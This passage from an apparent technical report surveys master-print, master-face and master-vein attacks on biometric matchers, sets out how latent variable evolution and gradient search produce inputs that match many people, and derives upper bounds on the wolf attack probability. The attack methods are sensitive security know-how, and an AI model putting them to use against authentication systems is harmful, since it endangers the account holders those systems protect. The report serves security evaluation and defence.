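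The 78% is an average over all 100 users in the face data, so it is a lower bound on the WAP. Let p(s) be the share of users whose classifier accepts the vector s. The average of p(s) over random vectors equals the average over users of each user's acceptance rate for random vectors, because both are averages over all pairs of a vector and a user. The average of p(s) is therefore 78%, so at least one vector must open at least 78% of the accounts, as in the proof that FAR ≤ WAP.

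A high acceptance rate for one user does not give such a lower bound on WAP. In the voice system with a random forest, one user's classifier accepted nearly every random vector, but the average acceptance rate over users was 1%. That user is a lamb, and the experiment shows only that the system's WAP is at least 1%.

To use a random vector, the attacker must send features directly to the classifier, bypassing the camera and the embedding network. Random images are a more demanding test, and the face system with the random forest accepted only 2% of them. But the radial support vector machine accepted 9% of random images, compared with 1% of random vectors. The embeddings of these images occupied a tiny part of the feature space, far from any real face, so each classifier probably treated most of them alike.

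### Training on noise

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues gave the classifier examples from the empty regions. For each user, they generated as many noise vectors as there were genuine samples and labelled the noise vectors as impostors. They drew each feature from a beta distribution that puts most of the noise near the ends of the range, especially the end further from the user's own average.

This remedy cut the random forest's acceptance of random vectors on faces from 78% to 0% and left its FAR at 3%. The paper's text says the acceptance rate fell below the FAR in every system, but its results table shows two exceptions, both for the linear support vector machine. It still accepted 11% of random vectors on faces, where its FAR was 6.5%, and 6% on voices, where its FAR was 3%. The remedy also raised the FAR in three systems: from 32.5% to 37.5% for the neural network on touch, from 32.5%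 to 34% for the linear support vector machine on touch, and from 5% to 6.5% for the linear support vector machine on faces.

The noise had little effect on how often the classifiers accepted random images, because it almost never fell in the small region where those images' embeddings lie. When the team also added the embeddings of random images to the training data, every face classifier accepted at most 3% of such images.

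Zhao and colleagues argue that once random inputs succeed less often than human ones, the FAR is a safe estimate of the attacker's chance of success. That is reasonable for an attacker who guesses at random. For one who searches for the best input, the FAR is normally only a lower bound on the WAP, so a low FAR doesn't show that the WAP is low. Retraining the classifiers removes an easy attack, but their WAP may still be high.

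### Evolving a fingerprint

A random vector doesn't look like a finger, and a quality check at the sensor may reject it. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, introduced a search that considers only realistic samples. They call it latent variable evolution, and it works as follows:

1. Train a generator on real fingerprints. The generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent variables, into an image. A second network learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
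2. Choose several lists of latent variables, generate an image from each, and count how many people each image matches.
3. Let an evolutionary algorithm draw new lists near the best ones. The algorithm, CMA-ES, also learns which latent variables should change together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the image that matches the most people.

The search needs only the matcher's decisions, so it works on systems whose inner workings are secret, whether or not they use neural networks. Bontrager and colleagues ran it for three days per print against VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint matcher.

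The experiments used a collection of 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, taken with the kind of small sensor found in smartphones. The search for an attack input used prints from half the people, and the test used prints from the other half. A phone stores several partial prints because the user places the finger slightly differently each time, and an input has to match only one of the stored prints.

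| False match rate for a pair of prints | Matches among people used in the search | Matches among new people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 29.4% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 89.4% | 76.7% |

Comparing 0.1% with 22.5% overstates what the search achieved, because the first figure is for one pair of prints and the second allows 12 comparisons per person. An ordinary stranger's print would match at least one of the 12 up to 1.2% of the time. The evolved print was therefore about 19 times as successful as an ordinary one, which is still a serious weakness. At the strictest setting, it matched only four of 360 people (1.1%), so that rate is very uncertain.

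An older method by Roy and others altered the list of minutiae in a template instead of generating an image. According to Bontrager and colleagues, its best single template matched 6.6% of people at the 0.1% setting, so the evolved print more than tripled the known lower bound. At the 0.01% setting, the older method did slightly better than the evolved print, matching 1.9% of people.

The evolved prints also worked on matchers that were not used in the search, but their success varied. Bontrager and colleagues tested two prints made for VeriFinger, one from a generator trained on sensor images and the other from a generator trained on inked prints. At the 0.1% setting, the inked-style print matched 23.1% of people on Bozorth3, an open-source matcher, and 0.8% on Innovatrics, a commercial one. The sensor-style print matched 2.8% on Bozorth3 and 3.6% on Innovatrics.

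### Master faces

Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, applied latent variable evolution to faces, using StyleGAN to generate convincing portraits from 512 latent variables. They scored each candidate by its average similarity to all the faces in the database instead of by how many it matched, because if none of the first candidates matches anybody, every count is zero and the counts can't guide the search. This is a compromise, like maximising a classifier's loss instead of its errors, because a face that is fairly similar to everybody might not be similar enough to match anyone.

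With this compromise, a master face evolved on one part of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection, matched 30% to 35% of the people in the other parts. The target was a neural matcher trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of celebrity photographs. The search generated 22 faces per round for 1,000 rounds and took less than a day on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

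These figures depend on a lenient threshold, set at the EER. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) set two of their three matchers to a much stricter threshold, at which they accepted about one stranger in a thousand. They also made the search more efficient by training a small neural network, during the search, to learn which latent variables tend to produce successful faces. In each round, the network helps pick 22 of 1,000 candidates to test on the matcher.

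The table below compares their results with those of *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a follow-up to the 2020 work that uses thresholds based on the EER. All rates are for people in LFW whom the search did not use.

| Source | Matcher | Ordinary false acceptance | One master face |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* | Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.3% | 34.7% |
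| | Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on MS-Celeb | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| | DR-GAN | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Shmelkin and colleagues | FaceNet | about 0.1% | 16.6% |
| | SphereFace | about 0.1% | 17.6% |
| | Dlib | not given | 21.6% |

The stricter threshold lowers a master face's success rate much less than it lowers a stranger's. At the EER, a master face succeeds about ten times as often as a stranger's face on the first matcher in the table. At a FAR of one in a thousand, it succeeds more than 160 times as often on FaceNet and SphereFace. The matchers differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but a low FAR doesn't guarantee a low WAP.

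Much of this success doesn't require evolutionary search. Shmelkin and colleagues generated faces at random and used 26,400 tests on the matcher to pick the best one. That face matched 9.9% of new people on FaceNet and 6.8% on SphereFace.

An attacker who has several tries needs faces that match different people. Shmelkin and colleagues evolved one master face, removed everybody it matched from the database, and evolved the next one on the remaining people. Nine such faces covered 43.8% of LFW on FaceNet, 44.2% on SphereFace and 63.9% on Dlib.

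These coverage figures were measured on the same 5,749 people used to evolve the faces, so they don't show how well nine faces would work on new people. For a single face on Dlib, the rate was only slightly lower for new people (21.6%) than for people used in the search (22.4%). The later faces may carry over less well because each was evolved on fewer people.

Requiring the input to look like a real face limits the attacker considerably. Shmelkin and colleagues grouped the Dlib embeddings of all 5,749 people into nine clusters and found that 91.6% of people were within the matching threshold of at least one cluster centre. An attacker who could submit embeddings directly would need only those nine points to match them. But when the researchers turned the points into pictures, Dlib detected a face in only two of the nine, and the best picture matched about 2% of people.

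### How well master faces carry over

Shmelkin and colleagues conclude that face authentication is "extremely vulnerable", even to an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. Results were more mixed in the two master-face studies that used other databases and matchers.

Changing the database often defeated the attack. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* tested five master faces on five matchers. Each face had been evolved with one matcher and one database. MOBIO is a collection of people recorded with mobile devices, and it varies more in pose and lighting than LFW. On its evaluation set, 22 of the 25 combinations of face and matcher produced no false matches. These include a face evolved on MOBIO's own training set and tested with the matcher used to evolve it. Oddly, that face matched 5.7% of people in LFW, where the ordinary rate was 0.3%.

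Results on other matchers varied more. A face evolved on LFW with DR-GAN matched 19.7% of new people from LFW on the Inception-ResNet-v2 matcher trained on CASIA-WebFace, and 26.3% on ArcFace, where an ordinary face matched 12.3%. But a face evolved with the MS-Celeb version of Inception-ResNet-v2 matched only 0.4% of people on the CASIA-WebFace version, fewer than an ordinary face would. The two versions have the same architecture, so the training data evidently matter a lot.

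An attacker who doesn't know which of two matchers he will face can include both in the search. A single face evolved on LFW with both DR-GAN and the CASIA-WebFace matcher matched 27.8% of new people on DR-GAN and 29.7% on the CASIA-WebFace matcher, only about five percentage points below the faces made for each matcher alone. Searching on two databases at once worked less well, and the algorithm tended to improve results on the easier database but not on the other.

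The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Shmelkin and colleagues test new people from the same collection on a known matcher, and find that the faces generalize well. The other studies show that an attacker with the wrong matcher or an unrepresentative database will often fail. Only the first kind of test matters for the WAP, which assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the matcher. A failed transfer from LFW to MOBIO doesn't show that the WAP is low on MOBIO, where a different face may do much better. With DR-GAN, a face evolved on MOBIO matched 12.1% of people in the evaluation set, compared with an ordinary rate of 1.3%.

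The uneven spread of embeddings may explain both the success and its limits. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* suggests that a master face lands in a dense area, where many people's embeddings lie within the matching threshold of it. Another matcher arranges the same people's embeddings differently, so the face may land in an empty area.

The dense areas seem to reflect the training data. Faces evolved with the CASIA-WebFace matcher alone were elderly men, and those evolved with the MS-Celeb matcher alone were boys. The paper attributes this to a shortage of old and young people in the training sets, which leaves the matcher poor at telling them apart. All eight main master faces were male, and the databases contained more men than women. A search that used only women from MOBIO produced female master faces.

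A rate measured on LFW, where only about 22% of the faces are female, may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for women. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), an extension of Shmelkin's work, adds tests on RFW, a more racially diverse collection. It also reports high success rates for faces that must pass both a 2D and a 3D matcher.

*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* includes tests in which master faces were shown to a camera on plain paper, photo paper and a laptop screen. The faces generally kept their ability to match. None of the matchers had a detector for such presentations, but many real systems do.

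### A small change that matches almost everybody

Latent variable evolution searches only the pictures that the generator can produce, using only scores to guide the search. An attacker with access to the network itself can follow its gradient. Amada and colleagues did this to alter photographs of real people, changing each pixel value by at most 10. At each step they chose a batch of other people's photographs and adjusted the pixels to reduce the average distance between the altered photograph's embedding and the embeddings of the batch.

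After 5,000 steps, they tested the photographs on people who had not appeared in the search, with the threshold at the EER. These are the average shares of LFW images that a photograph matched before and after the change:

| Network | Unaltered photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 6.6% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 6.7% | 58% |
| VGG | 6.3% | 34% |
| InsightFace | 5.7% | 25% |

Each figure averages over five starting photographs, so the best of the five did at least as well. For VGG2, the WAP on this test set is therefore at least 99% if the attacker can deliver the exact pixels. The five photographs had nearly identical success rates on VGG2, but on VGG the standard deviation was about eight percentage points, so the best photograph probably did noticeably better than the 34% average.

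The length of the search also mattered a lot. After 500 steps, the rate was 77% on VGG2 and 15% on VGG, and the VGG rate was less than half of VGG's final rate.

Amada and colleagues were surprised that one photograph could match so many people, since a 512-dimensional embedding has room for a very large number of well-separated identities. They infer that the embeddings are more concentrated than expected. Reducing the altered photograph's average distance to all the templates moves it towards their centre, where it can match people who don't match each other.

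The photographs worked poorly on networks other than the one used to make them. The best result was 10%, for photographs made with InsightFace and tested on SphereFace. Unaltered photographs matched between 7% and 11% of the images on SphereFace, so the attack gained little or nothing there.

### Master veins and a possible blind spot

The finger-vein rule that accepted an all-ambiguous pattern used hand-written formulas. *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) compares a hand-written matcher with three neural ones. The hand-written matcher follows a later design by Miura's group and measures how well two vein patterns overlap, while the neural matchers compare embeddings. In every attack, the team fed a finished vein pattern into the system, bypassing the sensor, and assumed that no check for fake or low-quality samples would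 stop it.

The researchers used latent variable evolution with a generator trained on vein patterns, and separately followed the gradient of a neural matcher. They also combined the two methods by applying the gradient search to the evolved pattern. In tests on 26 people whose veins were not used in the search, the hand-written matcher accepted ordinary impostors 9.0% of the time, the evolved vein pattern 71.8% of the time, and the combined one 88.8% of the time.

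An even simpler attack did better. It used unrealistic patterns from a generator that had failed to learn what veins look like, and the hand-written matcher accepted them at rates above 90% without any evolutionary search. As with random vectors, the matcher failed on inputs unlike any its designers had in mind.

The neural matchers appeared much safer. The best attack raised the acceptance rate from 2.3% to 6.1% on one, from 3.4% to 5.9% on another and from 1.3% to 3.5% on the third. On a second database, VERA, the hand-written matcher accepted the combined pattern 47.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for ordinary impostors. The neural matchers accepted each artificial pattern less than 1% of the time, although they accepted ordinary impostors 7% to 8% of the time.

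These low rates may be due more to the search than to the matchers. The gradient attack tried to make the network assign a pattern to only a selected 5% of the people in its training set, so a success rate of a few percent is roughly what one would expect. It also targeted the labels that the network uses during training, while the deployed matcher compares embeddings by angle. Nguyen and colleagues leave an attack on the angle to future work.

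They suggest that their neural matcher resisted evolutionary search because its training enforces a margin between the angles of different people's embeddings, which prevents dense clusters from forming. The face experiments cast doubt on this explanation. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* found dense areas in the embeddings of ArcFace, which is trained the same way. InsightFace is too, and when Amada and colleagues attacked its embeddings directly, a barely altered photograph matched about a quarter of the test images.

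## Can the maximum be computed exactly or bounded from above?

An attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum. To rule out a better input, an evaluator needs the exact maximum or an upper bound that holds for every allowed input. The exact maximum is usually infeasible to compute, even when the classifier is a weighted sum. Upper bounds are available for small networks and for some matchers, though they are often far above what any attack has achieved.

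### Three images and one shared change

Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly and the attacker may add d times a fixed pattern to all of them, where d is between −0.8 and 0.8. An image's margin is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the classifier gets the image wrong when the margin is negative.

| Image | Margin | Wrong label when | Margin at d = 0.8 |
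|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2d | d > 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1 + 2d | d < −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 − 1.5d | d > 0.667 | −0.2 |

An attacker who chooses d separately for each image can fool the classifier on all three, so the per-input adversarial error is 100%. With one shared d, he can fool it on at most two, because the margins of images 1 and 2 always add up to 2 and so can't both be negative. Choosing d = 0.8 fools it on images 1 and 3, so the worst-case universal error is 67%.

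The maximum is easy to compute in this example because the attacker controls a single number, d. One can list the values of d at which a margin crosses zero, test one point in each interval between them, and keep the highest count.

### Why linear rules are already hard

If the attacker controls two numbers instead of one, each margin is zero along a line, and these lines divide the plane into regions. The number of wrong labels is constant within each region, so testing one point per region still gives the exact maximum. But the number of regions grows very fast. With 100 images of 784 pixels each, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

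A shortcut that works in every case is very unlikely to exist. In *The densest hemisphere problem*, Johnson and Preparata (1978) studied the much simpler-sounding problem of finding the hemisphere that contains the most of n given points on a sphere in d dimensions. The problem came from political science. Each point represents a voter's preferences on d issues, and the axis of the best hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to support.

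A hemisphere with axis x contains the point P when x·P ≥ 0, so finding the densest hemisphere means finding the x that satisfies the most inequalities. Zhao and colleagues tested biometric systems with linear support vector machines, in which each user has separate weights w and a constant b, and the system accepts a feature vector s when w·s + b is positive. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the largest share of these inequalities that one s can satisfy. If every b is zero, computing it is the same problem, with the users' weights as the points and the attacker's input as the axis. A fast general method for computing the WAP of such systems would therefore also find the densest hemisphere.

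Johnson and Preparata prove that the hemisphere problem is NP-complete when the number of dimensions can grow, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for many famous problems that have no known fast algorithm. They prove this by translating a logic puzzle into points on a sphere. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that as many conditions as possible hold, each of the form "this variable is true or that one is false". The sign of each coordinate of x represents the value of one variable. Each condition becomes a point with entries of 4 or −4 for its two variables and a 1 in an extra coordinate.

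Suppose x has entries of 1 or −1 for the variables and 1.5 in the extra coordinate. A condition with one correct variable then gives 4 − 4 + 1.5 = 1.5, so its point is in the hemisphere. A condition with neither variable correct gives −4 − 4 + 1.5 = −6.5, which puts its point outside. Further points ensure that any winning x has roughly this form. The problem is therefore hard even when the only coordinates allowed are −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4.

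Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm whose running time grows as nᵈ⁻¹ log n for n points in a fixed number of dimensions d. They recommend it for about four dimensions or fewer. With 100 points in 784 dimensions, the formula gives more than 100⁷⁸³ steps.

A universal perturbation also has a size limit, which the hemisphere problem lacks, but this doesn't make the general problem easy. In *A Two-Phase Relaxation-Based Heuristic for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, Amaldi, Bruglieri and Casale describe the version with bounded variables as NP-hard too, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

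It is easy to get within a factor of two of the maximum, because for any axis, either the hemisphere around it or the opposite one contains at least half the points. But this only shows that the maximum is between 50% and 100%, which is useless as an upper bound. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee getting arbitrarily close to the maximum unless P = NP.

A single linear classifier with two labels is an exception. A shared perturbation shifts every image's total by the same number, so the problem reduces to the one-number case however many pixels there are. A neural network is closer to the hard case because, although its margin responds roughly linearly to small changes near each image, the slope differs between images.

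Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, cite a proof that exact verification is NP-hard even for a single image and a small network of the common ReLU type. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and software can often solve particular problems of moderate size. Zeng and colleagues therefore simplify the network until the remaining problem is of that kind.

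### How to bound the shared error of a network

A verifier is a program that proves statements about every allowed input. Zeng and colleagues built what they describe as the first verifier for universal perturbations. It works as follows:

1. Take n images with known labels and a limit ε on the change to each pixel value. For every image and every wrong label, consider the margin between the correct label and the wrong one as a function of the shared perturbation v.
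2. Replace each nonlinear unit of the network with straight lines above and below it. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z). If z is between −0.8 and 0.8, the output is at most (z + 0.8)/2, the line that joins the two ends. It is also at least 0 and at least z, and either can serve as the lower line.
3. Combine the lines layer by layer. The result is a linear lower bound on each margin, a·v + b, that holds for every allowed v.
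4. Let an integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, find the v for which the fewest images have all their lower bounds above zero.

Earlier verifiers used the first three steps but then computed the worst case for each image separately, as b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in a. This allows each image its own perturbation. The resulting per-input error is still a valid upper bound on the universal error, because it is never lower, but in the example it is 100% instead of 67%.

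The integer program keeps track of the fact that v is shared. For the three images it can be written as

maximise z₁ + z₂ + z₃, where each z is 0 or 1 and d is between −0.8 and 0.8, subject to

- 1 − 2d ≤ 2.6 × (1 − z₁)
- 1 + 2d ≤ 2.6 × (1 − z₂)
- 1 − 1.5d ≤ 2.6 × (1 − z₃).

Setting z₁ = 1 forces the first margin to be zero or less, so the image counts as mislabelled. Setting z₁ = 0 adds no constraint, because no margin exceeds 2.6. The sum is therefore the number of images that one d can cause to be mislabelled.

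A solver usually starts by letting the z values be fractions, which makes the problem easy. Here the best fractional total is about 2.13. The true maximum is a whole number no higher than that, so it is at most 2, and d = 0.8 achieves 2. In larger problems the solver has to fix some of the z values at 0 or 1 and repeat the calculation for each case. If it runs out of time, the highest fractional total among the unresolved cases is a valid upper bound.

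With 100 images and ten classes, the integer program of Zeng and colleagues has 1,000 variables that must be 0 or 1, because each image needs one for itself and one for each of its nine wrong labels. This count doesn't depend on the network's size. Encoding the whole network in the program would avoid the approximation in step 2, but the number of such variables would then be proportional to the number of neurons, making the program impractical to solve even for a network with a few thousand neurons.

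The result is sound, meaning that it never understates the worst-case error. If all the lower bounds for an image are above zero at some v, the true margins are too, and the network labels the image correctly. At every v, the number of images that pass the test is therefore at most the number labelled correctly. It follows that the lowest share that passes over all v, called the certified accuracy, is at most the network's accuracy under the worst shared perturbation. Subtracting the certified accuracy from 100% gives a certified upper bound on the worst-case universal error for those images.

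### Where the bound is loose

All the error enters with the straight lines, since the integer program solves the simplified problem exactly. A fourth image shows how the lines can inflate the count. Let its margin be

0.6 − max(0, d) + max(0, d − 0.4).

As d rises from 0 to 0.4, this falls from 0.6 to 0.2, then stays there. The network never mislabels the image, so the true maximum is two images out of four, or 50%.

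To bound this margin from below, we need an upper line for the first ReLU unit and a lower line for the second. The upper line is (d + 0.8)/2. If the lower line is 0, the lower bound on the margin is 0.2 − 0.5d, which is negative for d above 0.4. At d = 0.8, the integer program then counts images 1, 3 and 4 and gives an upper bound of 75%.

If the lower line for the second unit is d − 0.4 instead, the bound on the margin becomes −0.2 + 0.5d. On its own, this bound is worse, because it falls as low as −0.6, while the other never falls below −0.2. But it is negative only when d is below 0.4, where images 1 and 3 are safe. The integer program now counts at most two images, which is the true maximum.

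Three verifiers published in 2024 reduce this kind of looseness. RACoon, the verifier in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, chooses the lines for several images jointly, as in the example. RaVeN tracks how the network's internal values differ between two images that receive the same perturbation. RABBit also splits the problem into cases. Splitting at d = 0.4 would show that the fourth image's margin never falls below 0.2, because the lines are close enough in each half. However, each further split can double the number of cases.

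The bound gets looser as the size limit grows, because a wider range of inputs leaves more room between a ReLU unit and the lines that bound it. It also tends to get looser with depth, since each layer starts from the loose ranges computed for the one before.

### What verification has achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and two on CIFAR-10. Some of the networks had been adversarially trained, meaning they learned from images altered to fool them. The table gives selected certified accuracies, averaged over three runs of 100 images. Limits are on the 0–255 scale.

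| Data and network | Training | Limit | Separate changes | One shared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small | ordinary | 4 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-small | ordinary | 8 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | ordinary | 8 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | adversarial | 32 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-big | ordinary | 4 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-big | ordinary | 8 | 0% | 0% |
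| MNIST, Conv-big | adversarial | 16 | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| MNIST, Conv-big | adversarial | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | adversarial | 1 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | adversarial | 3 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | adversarial | 1 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | adversarial | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Taking the shared perturbation into account raised the certified accuracy by up to 12.7 percentage points. It made little difference when nearly every image was safe anyway, and none when the bounding lines were so loose that no image could be certified.

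The perturbation limits tested on CIFAR-10 are smaller than those used in attacks. Shafahi and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8, but even at a limit of 3, the verifier can't rule out a universal error of 67% on ResNet-2B or 100% on ResNet-4B.

Conv-big, the largest of the five networks, has about 2 million weights, based on its layer sizes. VGG-19, a common target of universal attacks, has about 144 million. Zeng and colleagues describe certifying ImageNet networks as a challenging open problem.

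They checked the bounds with three recent attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST networks. As the theory requires, no attack pushed the accuracy below the certified value. They also trained an MNIST network with a backdoor, a fixed pattern planted in the training data that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label. The pattern changed pixel values by at most 5. The certified accuracy dropped sharply before the limit on pixel changes reached 5, but it did not when the same network was trained on clean data. The drop would have been a warning to an evaluator who didn't know about the pattern, but not proof of a backdoor, because a loose bound can also cause a drop.

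A comparison of defences at a limit of 16 shows how loose the bounds can be. For a ResNet-4B network with ordinary training, accuracy was 98.6% under the most damaging of the three attacks, but certified accuracy was 0.3%, so the worst-case universal error is somewhere between 1.4% and 99.7%. The gap was much smaller for a network trained to be easy to certify, with 98.6% accuracy under attack and 95.7% certified. The paper labels these results CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracy of about 99% and the conflict with its other CIFAR-10 results suggest that they come from a different dataset, probably MNIST.

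Such a certificate covers only the images in the integer program. Zeng and colleagues extend it to the whole population by subtracting an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 MNIST images and a limit of 6, they conclude with 90% confidence that Conv-4-layer stays above 84.7% accuracy under any shared perturbation.

They also note that very large or unlimited perturbations yield only trivial results. Such a verifier therefore can't be used directly for WAP, because a wolf may be any image, which corresponds to a perturbation limit of 255. For neural matchers, ignoring the network and looking at the embedding space is more promising. If no point in that space matches more than 2% of templates, no image does either, regardless of how the network embeds it.

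### A bound for matchers with a true distance

The two bounds for matchers given here are this report's own derivations. The first applies to any matcher that accepts an input s when the distance between s and the template is at most t, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality.

Draw two templates independently from the population. The chance that s matches both is p(s)², where p(s) is the share of templates it matches. Whenever it does match both, the two templates are within 2t of each other. So p(s)² can't exceed the probability that two random templates are within 2t, and this holds for every s:

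WAP ≤ √( Pr[ two random templates lie within 2t ] ).

In a large population, the probability under the root is close to the system's false acceptance rate (FAR) at twice its threshold. If that rate is one in 10,000, no input, natural or artificial, matches more than 1% of templates. The evaluator can compute this bound from the distances between pairs of templates alone, without searching for a wolf.

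For a small database, counting the pairs directly works better. If s matches k of N templates, all k(k − 1)/2 pairs among those k must be within 2t. If the database contains no such pair, the highest success rate is 1/N, as with the observed irises. The square-root formula gives a looser bound of 1/√N here, because two random draws pick the same template with probability 1/N. For 10,000 templates, that is 1% instead of 0.01%.

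The bound becomes useless when 2t reaches the typical distance between two strangers' templates, because the probability under the root is then close to 1. Two random 2,048-bit strings differ in about 1,024 places, so the threshold has to be well below 512. For embeddings compared by angle, which is also a true distance, two strangers' templates in a high-dimensional space are typically about 90° apart, so the threshold must be below 45° (a cosine above 0.71). A cosine threshold of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of 69.5°. Nearly every pair of templates is within twice that angle, 139°, so the bound is about 100%.

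The bound can be very loose even when it is useful. In *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics*, Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi (2023) model templates as uniformly random bit strings. They consider this realistic for systems that scramble each template with a random token. In such a population every string matches the same share of templates, so the WAP is the fraction of all strings that lie within distance t of a given string. For 2,048 bits and a threshold of 400, the WAP is about 2⁻⁵⁹⁴, while the doubled-threshold bound is about 2⁻³⁸, which is still less than one in 200 billion.

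Even when templates are uniformly distributed, a string may happen to lie near several templates in a fixed database and so match more of them than expected. Durbet and colleagues regard an exact characterisation of security as intractable, because it would require computing the size of the region where three or more balls around the templates overlap.

The proof fails for matchers that don't use a true distance, such as the finger-vein rule. The framework of Inuma and colleagues allows these matchers because it requires only that a dissimilarity be symmetric, nonnegative, and zero between a point and itself.

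### A bound for embeddings compared by angle

The second bound still works at many of the lenient thresholds where doubling the angle fails. Suppose all embeddings have length one and the matcher accepts s against template T when their cosine s·T is at least c, where c is positive. Let M be the second-moment matrix of the templates, which is the average of TTᵀ. For any s of length one, sᵀMs is the average of (s·T)² over all templates. Each matching template contributes at least c² to this average and the others contribute at least zero, so sᵀMs is at least c² × p(s). It is also at most λ, the largest eigenvalue of M. Therefore

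WAP ≤ λ / c².

The eigenvalues of M add up to 1 because the embeddings have length one. If the templates are spread evenly over 512 dimensions, each eigenvalue is 1/512, or about 0.00195. With c = 0.35, the bound is 0.00195 / 0.1225, or about 1.6%. An evaluator can compute λ from a sample of templates in seconds.

This bound becomes useless once λ reaches c², which is 0.1225 for a threshold of 0.35. That can easily happen if the embeddings lean in a common direction. If the average of all templates has length 0.2 and the remaining variation is evenly spread, λ is about 0.042 and the bound is 34%.

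Treating the average separately gives a better result in such cases. Let m be the length of the average template and σ² the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which measures variation around that average. As long as m is less than c, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about how often a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, gives

WAP ≤ σ² / (σ² + (c − m)²).

In the example, this reduces the bound from 34% to 7.7%.

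If the templates were uniformly distributed over the whole sphere in 512 dimensions, the best input would match only about one in 10¹⁶ at c = 0.35, not 1.6%. M doesn't contain enough information to prove this, because the same matrix can arise if 1.6% of templates have a cosine of exactly 0.35 with some direction s and all the others are perpendicular to it. An attacker who submits s then matches 1.6% of templates, so no upper bound below 1.6% can follow from M alone.

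*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) is more reassuring about faces, estimating that one master face could match only a negligible share of people in real systems. The estimate assumes that a network separates people perfectly, so that no two people match each other. The share is the number of people a master face could match, divided by the number who could fit on the whole sphere under this assumption. With a distance threshold of 0.4, it is 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. The researchers solved the problem numerically for three to ten dimensions, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to the much larger embeddings of real systems.

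This is an estimate, not a proved bound, and it depends on people filling the available space evenly. Real populations occupy a tiny fraction of it. Suppose 5,749 people (the number in Labeled Faces in the Wild) have random 512-dimensional embeddings, each with a cosine of 0.35 to a fixed direction s. Two such people have a cosine of about 0.12 with each other, and the chance that any of the 16.5 million pairs reaches the threshold of 0.35 is about 2%. The network therefore separates these people almost perfectly, but an attacker who can submit s matches all of them. The eigenvalue bound would reveal this danger, because λ is then at least 0.35², which makes the bound 100%.

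Terhörst and colleagues also tested published master faces on six newer face recognition networks. At a threshold where one stranger in a thousand matches, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. The faces had been made for other networks, so these rates are weak lower bounds on what a search against the newer networks could achieve. Computing λ for each of the six would show whether a low upper bound also holds.

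## How should a maximum measured on a sample be reported?

Suppose an attacker tests a million candidate inputs on the same 1,000 templates, and each input would match exactly 10% of all people. Most of the inputs will match about 100 templates, but if their results are independent, the best will match close to 150 by chance. The attacker will then report a success rate of about 15%, which is too high because the same input will match only about 10% of new people. But if some input he never tried matches 40% of people, 15% is too low as an estimate of the system's wolf attack probability (WAP).

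### Two errors with different remedies

Write p(a) for the true success rate of an object a over the whole population, and p̂(a) for its rate on the sample. Let â be the object the search picked and M the maximum over all allowed objects. Then

M − p̂(â) = [M − p(â)] − [p̂(â) − p(â)].

The first bracket is the shortfall of the search, which is 30 points in the example and can never be negative. The second is the measurement error, which is 5 points. Selection bias tends to make this error positive when the evaluator scores â on the same cases used to pick it, because the choice favours objects that scored well on those cases by chance.

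Testing â on new cases removes the selection bias because the measurement error then averages zero. It doesn't change the error in the first bracket, which can be reduced only by a better search and limited only by an upper bound. A longer search on the same data often reduces that error but increases the measurement error, so the score can keep rising after the true success rate has stopped improving.

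Selection bias can be large. The success rate of the fingerprint evolved by Bontrager and colleagues fell from 29.4% to 22.5% on new people. The search in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* selects twice, first keeping the best of 22 faces in each round and then the best of these winners. More data usually reduces the bias. The universal perturbations computed from 10,000 images in 2017 worked almost as well on new images.

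### Confidence limits for one candidate and for many

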